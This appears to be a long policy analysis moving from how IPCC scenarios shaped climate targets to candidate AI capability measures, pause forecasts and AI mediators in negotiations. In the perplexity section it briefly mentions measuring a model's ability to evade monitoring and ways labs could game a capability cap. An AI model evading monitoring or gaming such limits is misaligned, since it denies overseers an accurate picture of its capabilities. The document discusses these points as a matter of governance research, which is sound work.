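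The new pathways depended heavily on carbon removal. According to Hansson and colleagues, the report's scenarios remove between 260 and 1,080 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, with BECCS alone removing 550 billion tonnes on average. That average is more than the 500 billion tonnes that the IPCC later estimated the world could emit from 2020 onward and still have an even chance of staying at 1.5°C.

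Before publication, 796 experts and 65 governments submitted 40,001 comments on the report's drafts. Hansson and colleagues read all 717 comments on BECCS in three parts of the second draft. Critics thought that the report favoured BECCS, made unrealistic assumptions about it and neglected alternatives. The IPCC authors made many of the requested changes. In other cases they replied that a point lay outside the report's scope or mandate, or that the literature they had to assess did not cover it. The drafts became clearer about uncertainty, but Hansson and colleagues judge that the revisions did not resolve the main objection, that the report made BECCS appear workable on a huge scale. The IPCC authors' defence is partly fair, since an assessment can only cover published research. But when most of that research was done because the report was commissioned, this rule protects the modellers'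 choices from criticism.

Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the UN climate conference in Katowice from "welcoming" the report. The report still had a large effect. The IPCC had found that global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050 in 1.5°C pathways. A week after publication the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten its own target, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 law. By the time of the Dubai stocktake, countries with some kind of neutrality target produced 87% of world GDP.

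Governments chose the temperature limit without the models, but the models supplied the 2050 date for net zero. The IPCC's date applied to global carbon dioxide emissions. Total greenhouse gases reach net zero only around the 2070s, and in some pathways they never do. Britain and the EU nevertheless set 2050 as a national date for all greenhouse gases, which is stricter. China chose 2060 and India 2070. A global average does not show which countries should reach net zero earlier or later, so these choices are evidence of national politics more than of modelling.

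### Do scenarios make the futures they describe?

Beck and Mahony argue that IPCC scenarios have a "world-making" power, in that a scenario can help to bring about the future it was meant only to describe. Governments can only debate futures that somebody has described in enough detail. When the IPCC includes a speculative future in its reports, officials start to treat it as a practical option and give less thought to futures that no modeller has worked out. Beck and Mahony note that modellers usually know the limits of their work and try to explain them, but that these explanations get lost before the results reach the people who use them.

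BECCS is their best example. It was a marginal idea before 2007, but after RCP2.6 governments discussed exceeding a carbon budget and removing the excess carbon later as an ordinary part of climate policy. The effect on net zero targets after 2018 also supports their argument. The 1.5°C goal fits the argument less well, because governments adopted it when modellers had hardly described such a world. Hansson and colleagues cite research suggesting that modellers had anticipated the goal and helped policymakers formulate it, so the influence may have run in both directions.

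The evidence for world-making is much weaker for emissions themselves. If scenarios made the futures they describe, one would expect national plans to move towards them, but the pathways cut emissions by 43% by 2030 and the pledges by 2% to 5%. BECCS has also remained tiny compared with its scale in the pathways. The spread of cheap solar and wind power, one of the biggest real changes, seems to have been faster than the models projected. More scenarios failed vetting on solar and wind than on any other test, and many of those figures were probably too low, since modellers have often underestimated solar power.

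Beck and Mahony could reply that their claim is about what governments consider possible, and that the promise of future removals may explain why governments cut emissions so little now. That would make the argument hard to test, because either a closing gap or a persistent one would support it. A better test would check whether governments that plan on large removals cut less in the near term than similar governments that do not. Until someone does this, simpler explanations for weak pledges remain, such as the cost of cutting emissions and the influence of fossil fuel producers. So the scenarios have probably changed goals, vocabulary and research agendas a good deal, with little visible effect on how much countries emit.

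### A total without shares

Governments could agree on 43% partly because they did not have to settle who would make the cuts. In an invented example, three countries together emit 100 units and agree to cut 43 units. Country A is rich, emits 40 units and produced 70% of the group's past emissions. Country B emits 40 and produced 25%. Country C emits 20 and produced 5%. They can divide the cut in proportion to current or past emissions.

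| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares based on current emissions | 17 | 17 | 9 | 43 |
| Shares based on past emissions | 30 | 11 | 2 | 43 |
| Each country offers its smaller share | 17 | 11 | 2 | 30 |

All three accept the same total cut and can defend their offers as fair, yet the offers fall nearly a third short of it. The actual gap is far larger, so disagreement about fairness can explain only part of it.

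In the acid rain talks, RAINS gave each government a national figure that it could accept or reject. Climate models produce regional results, but the UNFCCC has never used them to assign cuts. Many developing countries would reject the results because the models minimize total cost, and rich countries would be unlikely to accept the division of cuts that fairness studies recommend. In Dubai, governments called on each other to contribute to global efforts "in a nationally determined manner", as the Paris Agreement provides.

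Governments fought over any number that pointed to particular countries. The LMDC, a group of developing countries that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia, wanted the text to state that developed countries had caused most past emissions and used up most of the carbon budget. The United States, Australia and Canada opposed this. A sentence on past emissions was missing from the draft of 11 December but returned in the final text. It included the finding that the world had already used about four fifths of the budget for 1.5°C, without mentioning which countries had used it. China complained that governments had ignored another IPCC finding, that North America and Europe account for 39% of historical emissions and Eastern Asia for 12%.

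Developing countries won a paragraph in the stocktake on an older IPCC figure, under which developed countries would cut emissions by 25% to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Developed countries had resisted any such reference, arguing that the stocktake covered only the period since the Paris Agreement took effect. In the paragraph, governments noted that developed countries had missed the target. This is the only emissions cut in the stocktake that governments quoted with its range, and the only one for which they named the countries responsible.

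The shared total still gives everyone the same standard for judging the sum of all pledges, and no government in Dubai disputed that the sum was far too small. The models produced agreement on that limited point, although the temperature goals came from diplomacy.

### Disputes over the Seventh Assessment

Governments disagree about whether all three of the next main IPCC reports must be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at the COP33 climate conference in late 2028. They have failed to settle the question at six meetings in a row since 2024. At the Hangzhou meeting in early 2025, delegates also argued over the reports' outlines, and the session finished more than 30 hours late (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that a compromise with longer deadlines failed in Lima that October.

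According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in calling for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come after the stocktake. Small island states want all the reports in time for it. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the case for waiting. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years, and opponents of the faster schedule say it would "politicise" the science. Small teams in poorer countries would find a rushed review hardest. But a delay also suits oil exporters that would prefer the stocktake to have no new findings on fossil fuels, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a country wants more time for the science or wants to keep those findings out.

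In Addis Ababa in October 2026 delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase, when experts do the preparatory work for ministers, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, the report on cutting emissions, which assesses the scenarios, would come too late for that phase. Options 1 and 4 would still deliver it in time for ministers at COP33.

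The session ended without a decision, and the dispute spread to the budget because some governments objected to proposals that seemed to favour one timetable. At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable decision until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the budget a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten could take part.

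The scenarios are also in dispute. In May 2026 Carbon Brief published a factcheck of President Trump's claims about the IPCC and RCP8.5, the highest of the pathways that came out of the 2007 process. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) describes the next set for climate modellers, with medium scenarios anchored to current policy and low ones aligned with current international agreements. Its contact author, Detlef van Vuuren, also led the team that produced the original 2.6 pathway. The earlier pathways helped to shape the Paris goals, and the new set takes those goals as a starting point, so a match between its low scenarios and the Paris Agreement will not be independent support for the agreement.

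The IPCC still keeps itself separate from scenario production. Scenario Compass' *Contribution to IPCC AR7* is an open call for modelling teams to submit their results, and the scientists behind it stress that the IPCC did not issue the call.

Skea said in April 2026 that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. They missed that deadline. If he was right, delegates to the second stocktake will have no newer IPCC assessment of scenarios, and will probably judge their progress against the 43% cut again, two years before it is due.

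## Measures and forecasts that AI governance talks could share

Talks on AI have no agreed figure like the 43% cut in emissions. To agree on one, governments would need a measure of how capable an AI system is and a forecast of what a proposed limit would achieve. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop such measures and forecasts. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development.

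### Compute, test scores and time horizons

Some laws already use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law applies to developers that use more than 10^26. Companies calculate training compute from their own records, and outsiders estimate it from chips and electricity. It would be useful in a treaty because a company can calculate it before training starts.

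A compute threshold works only if the compute needed for a dangerous model stays roughly constant. If better methods cut it by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable in the world. Outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so an inspector who relied on them would have applied the threshold to the wrong models.

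A capability index measures results instead of effort. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the theory's simplest form, a model with ability θ passes a test item of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), which is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when θ is one unit higher. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models therefore do not all have to take the same tests.

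The index's result depends on which tests it includes, and tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Models can't legitimately score much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Whoever maintains the index must therefore keep adding harder tests.

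An index score also has a margin of error. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so countries could dispute whether it complied with a treaty limit of 155. And an index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them, because ten points may not mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

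METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

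The choice of a 50% success rate affects how much development a treaty limit would allow. Suppose that doubling a task's length halves a model's odds of success. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of less than 7 hours at 80%, because raising the odds from even to four to one requires a task a quarter as long. At the current pace, horizons grow fourfold in about seven months. A treaty that set a 27-hour limit at 80% would therefore allow about seven months more development than one that set it at 50%.

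The horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* (2025) objected that METR's short tasks were mostly easy and that the long ones also needed specialist knowledge, so the horizon reflects several abilities at once. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, since that means paying skilled people to spend days on each.

Different measures of the same progress can also give different results. Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Delegations would cite the first figure to argue for urgent limits and the second to argue against them.

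### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI made the most developed proposal for a shared measure in late 2026, and people began arguing about the proposal within days. It concerns perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Engineers average −log p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss, in natural logarithms, is 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four options each time.

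In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and a basis for shared safety standards. Each company would promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

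Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they help its competitors. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

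On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity.

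Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for many kinds of limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss is a poor limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, to teach the model to write code and solve problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

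| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A treaty that banned models with a loss below 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

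This evidence is strong, but it depends on AECI, a measure that Anthropic controls and that outsiders can't fully check because it includes Anthropic's internal tests. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of models like o1 and o3, if reinforcement learning trains them on problems that resemble the tests.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best models overall, with a 95% confidence range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so two years under a cap would bring about one year's normal gains. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a cap would put much more effort into improving their models in other ways.

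Kaplan's second objection is that companies can manipulate the number. Under a cap, a company gains by making its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing Z, and since −log 0 is infinite, one such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the training data and algorithms.

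Companies can also get different numbers without cheating. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.80. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for GPT-4o splitting text differently from GPT-4. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this problem. Each lab also measures loss with its own code and text, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a common test text.

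Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. Companies could also use the wait to develop better training methods, and progress would then jump when the limit was relaxed. Larsen and colleagues share that worry but still support the proposal, because an imperfect standard could be improved once it was in place. They would also like it to restrict research on new pretraining methods.

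The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that labs are hard to compare and that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan was willing to share data with OpenAI and proposed combining measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither could offer a way to translate a number into a level of danger. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The European critical loads linked a quantity of acid to harm in a particular soil, but researchers have found no such link for perplexity. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a political choice, much like Koh's 15% return.

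### What a pause would achieve

Even if governments agreed on a measure, they would want to know how much a given limit would delay dangerous AI. The first such forecasts have appeared.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

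That is 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The result depends mainly on the assumption that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, so the January run will presumably start from better methods than a November run would have. If every leading company had stopped all its research for six weeks, the same reasoning would give a delay of about six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

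Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they answer different questions. A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a close race, and it gives the security team six more weeks before the new model exists. It may still hardly change the date at which some company builds something dangerous. Before quoting either figure, a delegation asking "how long is the pause?" should decide whether it means the delay to one company's model or the delay to that date.

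Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for an alternative policy, a 15% cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable.

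| Policy | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | full automation of AI research | 2 months |
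| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | intelligence explosion | about a year |

Readers can compare these rows only if they check which milestone each one uses. The delays to superintelligence are longer because a wait that applies to every model adds up as the models improve. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence. The group also campaigns for compute caps, the policy that does best in the table, but it has put a version of the model online where users can explore policies.

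How the equations combine people and computers also affects which policy looks best. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computers. In his equation, progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. If both triple, progress triples. Tripling labour alone would multiply progress by only 3^0.55, or 1.8, so ignoring the extra compute overstates AI's contribution. With the correction, AI's share falls below 50%, and limits on research compute look more attractive.

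Some model results hold across very different estimates of the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and making AI more capable. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is an input, and Gan tried a high value and a low one. Moving compute from customers to safety early on cut the risk from 75% to 51% with the high value and from 25% to 14% with the low one. In both cases, this did almost as well as the best tested rule that also slowed capability research. Two governments that disagreed this much about the danger could therefore support the same policy. They would still have to accept Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

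A compute cap also needs a definition of what it caps. In an example disclosure from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% on other research. Under a cap, companies would have an incentive to relabel some of the 64%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capability work, because a missed case does more harm than a wrongly included one. The seabed delegates faced a similar problem with attributable net proceeds, where an obscure definition mattered more than the headline percentages. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit, including a waiting period, needs audited compute reports, since a company could otherwise break the rule on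 computers that nobody monitors.

### Bodies that could host a shared assessment

The companies and research groups above are mostly American, and other governments will probably want a more neutral source. They already have two international assessments to draw on.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advise the writers, who have the final say on the text. The report's mandate is to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, without recommending policies. A full edition came out in January 2025, followed by two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026. The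 United States declined to back the second edition.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel is to publish a yearly summary of research on non-military AI, and the summary should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Their first report was due in July 2026 in Geneva, at the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments and others discuss AI but cannot set binding rules. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

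Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact has no members or text yet. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and a shared measure would most need independent checks and disclosure.

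Some in the industry support a body that can do more than assess. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki called in June 2026 for an international organisation that could slow frontier development if necessary. None of the three initiatives has that power.

### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, were among those who proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the IPCC. The argument for such a panel is that governments debate more usefully once they agree on the facts, as they did in Dubai on the shortfall in climate pledges. The UN's AI panel may have an advantage over the climate modellers, because its rules require members from a range of countries and institutions.

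Critics can point to such a panel's limited access to evidence. IPCC authors assess published research, and most of the important climate evidence is public, whereas a few companies hold most of the important evidence on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the deepest outside look at a leading AI company so far. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern, but readers now have to take METR's word for the conclusions. An international panel limited to published work would know less than METR did.

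AI also changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC stopped accepting scenarios in October 2021, and governments used the results in Dubai 26 months later. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would handle tasks about 150 times as long after a similar delay. At that rate, a yearly report based on year-old evidence would understate time horizons by a factor of ten. The International AI Safety Report's short updates help, but a limit tied to the latest figure would need something closer to continuous measurement.

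EMEP, the monitoring network behind the European acid rain talks, is a better comparison for that job than the IPCC. The nearest equivalent in AI is the network of national AI safety institutes that nine governments and the European Commission launched in 2024, which has run joint tests of models. But anyone could collect acid rain on public land, while the companies that run the most capable AI models decide who may test them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by letting evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and track figures such as how much of its AI research is done by AI. This access is voluntary, and no treaty yet obliges other companies to match it.

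## What happens when an AI system mediates or advises in a negotiation

Negotiators can bring AI systems into talks without first agreeing on how to measure AI. A system can answer a delegate's questions, propose compromise text to all sides, or bargain on one party's behalf.

| Use | What goes in | What the system does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A delegate's question and a set of documents | Finds relevant passages and writes a reply from them | An answer that only that delegate sees |
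| Proposing compromise text | Every party's views, often given in confidence | Drafts text that all of them are likely to accept | A proposal that any party can reject |
| Bargaining for a party | That party's goals and limits | Makes, accepts and refuses offers | A deal, sometimes without a human check |

### A bot for the high seas treaty

The best-documented case of the first use is the treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, known as the BBNJ Agreement. Governments adopted it in June 2023 after almost two decades of talks, and it came into force on 17 January 2026 (University of Oxford, 2026). Like the seabed mining rules, it falls under the Law of the Sea Convention. It covers protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and the sharing of benefits from marine genetic resources, the genetic material of sea life that companies may turn into products.

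*AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) describes a bot that Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues built in 2023 to answer questions about the treaty. They gave it documents from the last negotiating session, including the final text, earlier drafts, governments' proposals and statements, and news reports. A program split these into passages of about a paragraph and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user types a question, the program finds the passages with the closest numbers and sends up to about 2,250 words of them to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which writes the answer.

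The bot did well when the documents contained a direct answer. It correctly listed the steps of an environmental impact assessment and summarised how companies would pay for using genetic resources. Ordinary ChatGPT had no training data from after September 2021, so it could only describe what governments had been discussing. But some of the bot's answers were wrong.

| Question | Bot's answer | Correct answer |
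|---|---|---|
| Are marine genetic resources the common heritage of mankind? | Yes | The treaty does not go that far |
| How does the treaty define cumulative impacts? | It offers options A and B | It has one definition; the options came from earlier talks |
| How many members will the benefit-sharing committee have? | The documents do not specify | Fifteen |
| Does the preamble mention equity? | Yes | No, the word appears only in Article 7 |

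The first mistake is the most serious, because the "common heritage" is the legal principle behind the seabed mining rules. A delegate who relied on the bot would have claimed a right that developing countries did not win. The second can easily be fixed by leaving old drafts out of the database. The third is harder to explain, because the program had sent GPT-3.5 the passage with the right number.

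Other answers were one-sided. Even when Ziegler and colleagues asked for the perspective of developing countries, the bot replied that benefit-sharing was a priority in the treaty, a claim they say most negotiators from those countries would dispute. UN documents celebrate what governments achieved, and diplomats express complaints so politely that an outside reader can miss them. Many complaints are never written down. The bot gave more useful answers when the question named the Pacific island states and asked what they had proposed, but users have to know whose views are missing to ask that.

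The wording of a question also affected the answer. The bot defended the rules on impact assessments when the researchers called them a failure of the UN and asked for their shortcomings, but it listed several objections when they asked what developing countries criticised. Ziegler and colleagues treat these as substantially the same question, which is debatable, since only the first asserts a failure. Still, the wording works like an assumption that the user sets without noticing, and asking the same thing in several ways is an easy form of sensitivity analysis.

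Ziegler and colleagues concluded that chatbots that advise negotiators could both help and harm fairness between delegations. Officials from small governments change jobs often and enter talks with little background, so they benefit from quick briefings and from help writing formal UN prose in a second language. But they may also repeat the chatbot's one-sided answers or stop building their own expertise. Rich countries could also cut training programmes, arguing that a chatbot is enough.

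This evidence shows that the errors happen, but not how often. Ziegler and colleagues, who published the study in *npj Ocean Sustainability* in June 2025, chose example conversations, looked deliberately for bias, and did not count the errors. They found fewer mistakes with GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 would probably avoid most of those in the table. But the bias persisted with GPT-4, and no model can retrieve a complaint that nobody wrote down. *ChatBBNJ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar system from the Ocean University of China. A delegate could ask both systems a question, but two bots that read the same official documents would probably miss the same complaints.

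### Drafting what everyone can accept

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people. Group members each write an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

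Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found the AI's text clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. It included the minority's position about as well as the human text did. Disagreement fell in groups that used the mediator but not in groups that talked without one. The results held when researchers repeated the test with a citizens' assembly that reflected the British population. The 56% preference is modest, so an AI mediator's bigger advantage is that it can serve hundreds of groups at once.

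Later research is mixed. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI system to think through their views before a group discussion. In their groups, the distance between the most extreme opinions then shrank by 0.56 during the discussion, compared with 0.45 after a static version of the exercise and 0.37 in the remaining groups. About two thirds of the convergence would therefore have happened without the AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

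Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a negotiation, because the parties had something to trade. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested an idea that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. Two parties first sign a deal. A mediator then interviews each in confidence and proposes a better one, which replaces the first only if both accept. Once the parties have signed, their secrets lose their value as leverage. For example, a buyer in a hurry hides the deadline while the price is open, but can safely reveal it afterwards.

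Yang and Nyarko had 344 people negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 mediated after the deal. Of the 75 pairs it served, 65 accepted its proposal. It kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and added terms that few pairs had thought of themselves, such as the closing date, the payment method and who would handle the transfer. Average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among pairs without a mediator.

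The proposals that both sides accepted count as joint gains, but the participants had little to lose by accepting them. Each could earn a bonus for a good overall agreement, on price and other terms, and nobody had to carry the terms out. Yang and Nyarko also point out that pairs without the mediator had no interview, so the extra attention may explain some of the satisfaction. Governments would have a further reason for caution, because a deadline or weakness they confide after one treaty could hurt them in the next.

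Hale and Gratch (2026) studied angrier exchanges in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. Each of the 164 participants played a seller arguing with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, about a refund and hostile reviews. Some disputes were mediated by an AI system based on GPT-5, some by a recruited person without special training, and some had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
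|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |
| None | 59 | 54% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The mediators' behaviour differed much more. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers' negative emotions fell after its messages. The AI also appeared to find more joint gains when the two sides cared about different things, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that a trained mediator would be harder to outperform.

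### Bargaining on someone's behalf

An AI system that makes the offers itself can do better than one that only advises, but people seem reluctant to let it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, so everyone could gain from the right trades, but the values were private. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. All three kinds used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could always ignore the help.

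| Kind of help | Change in the share of possible gains that groups achieved | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: suggests a move first | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach: comments on the player's plan | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Agent: moves without asking | +8.4 points | 19% |

People playing without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains, but that figure comes from an earlier experiment whose players may have differed in other ways. The agent's result was statistically significant on its own, but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. They attribute the gap to players changing or ignoring the adviser's suggestions and going back to cautious, even-looking swaps.

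Players had only 60 seconds for each turn, and the model took about ten seconds to reply. Diplomats can study a suggestion overnight, so an AI adviser may be more useful in a treaty negotiation than in this game. But they may also be right to treat its advice with caution, because the chips in the game had fixed values and treaty clauses do not.

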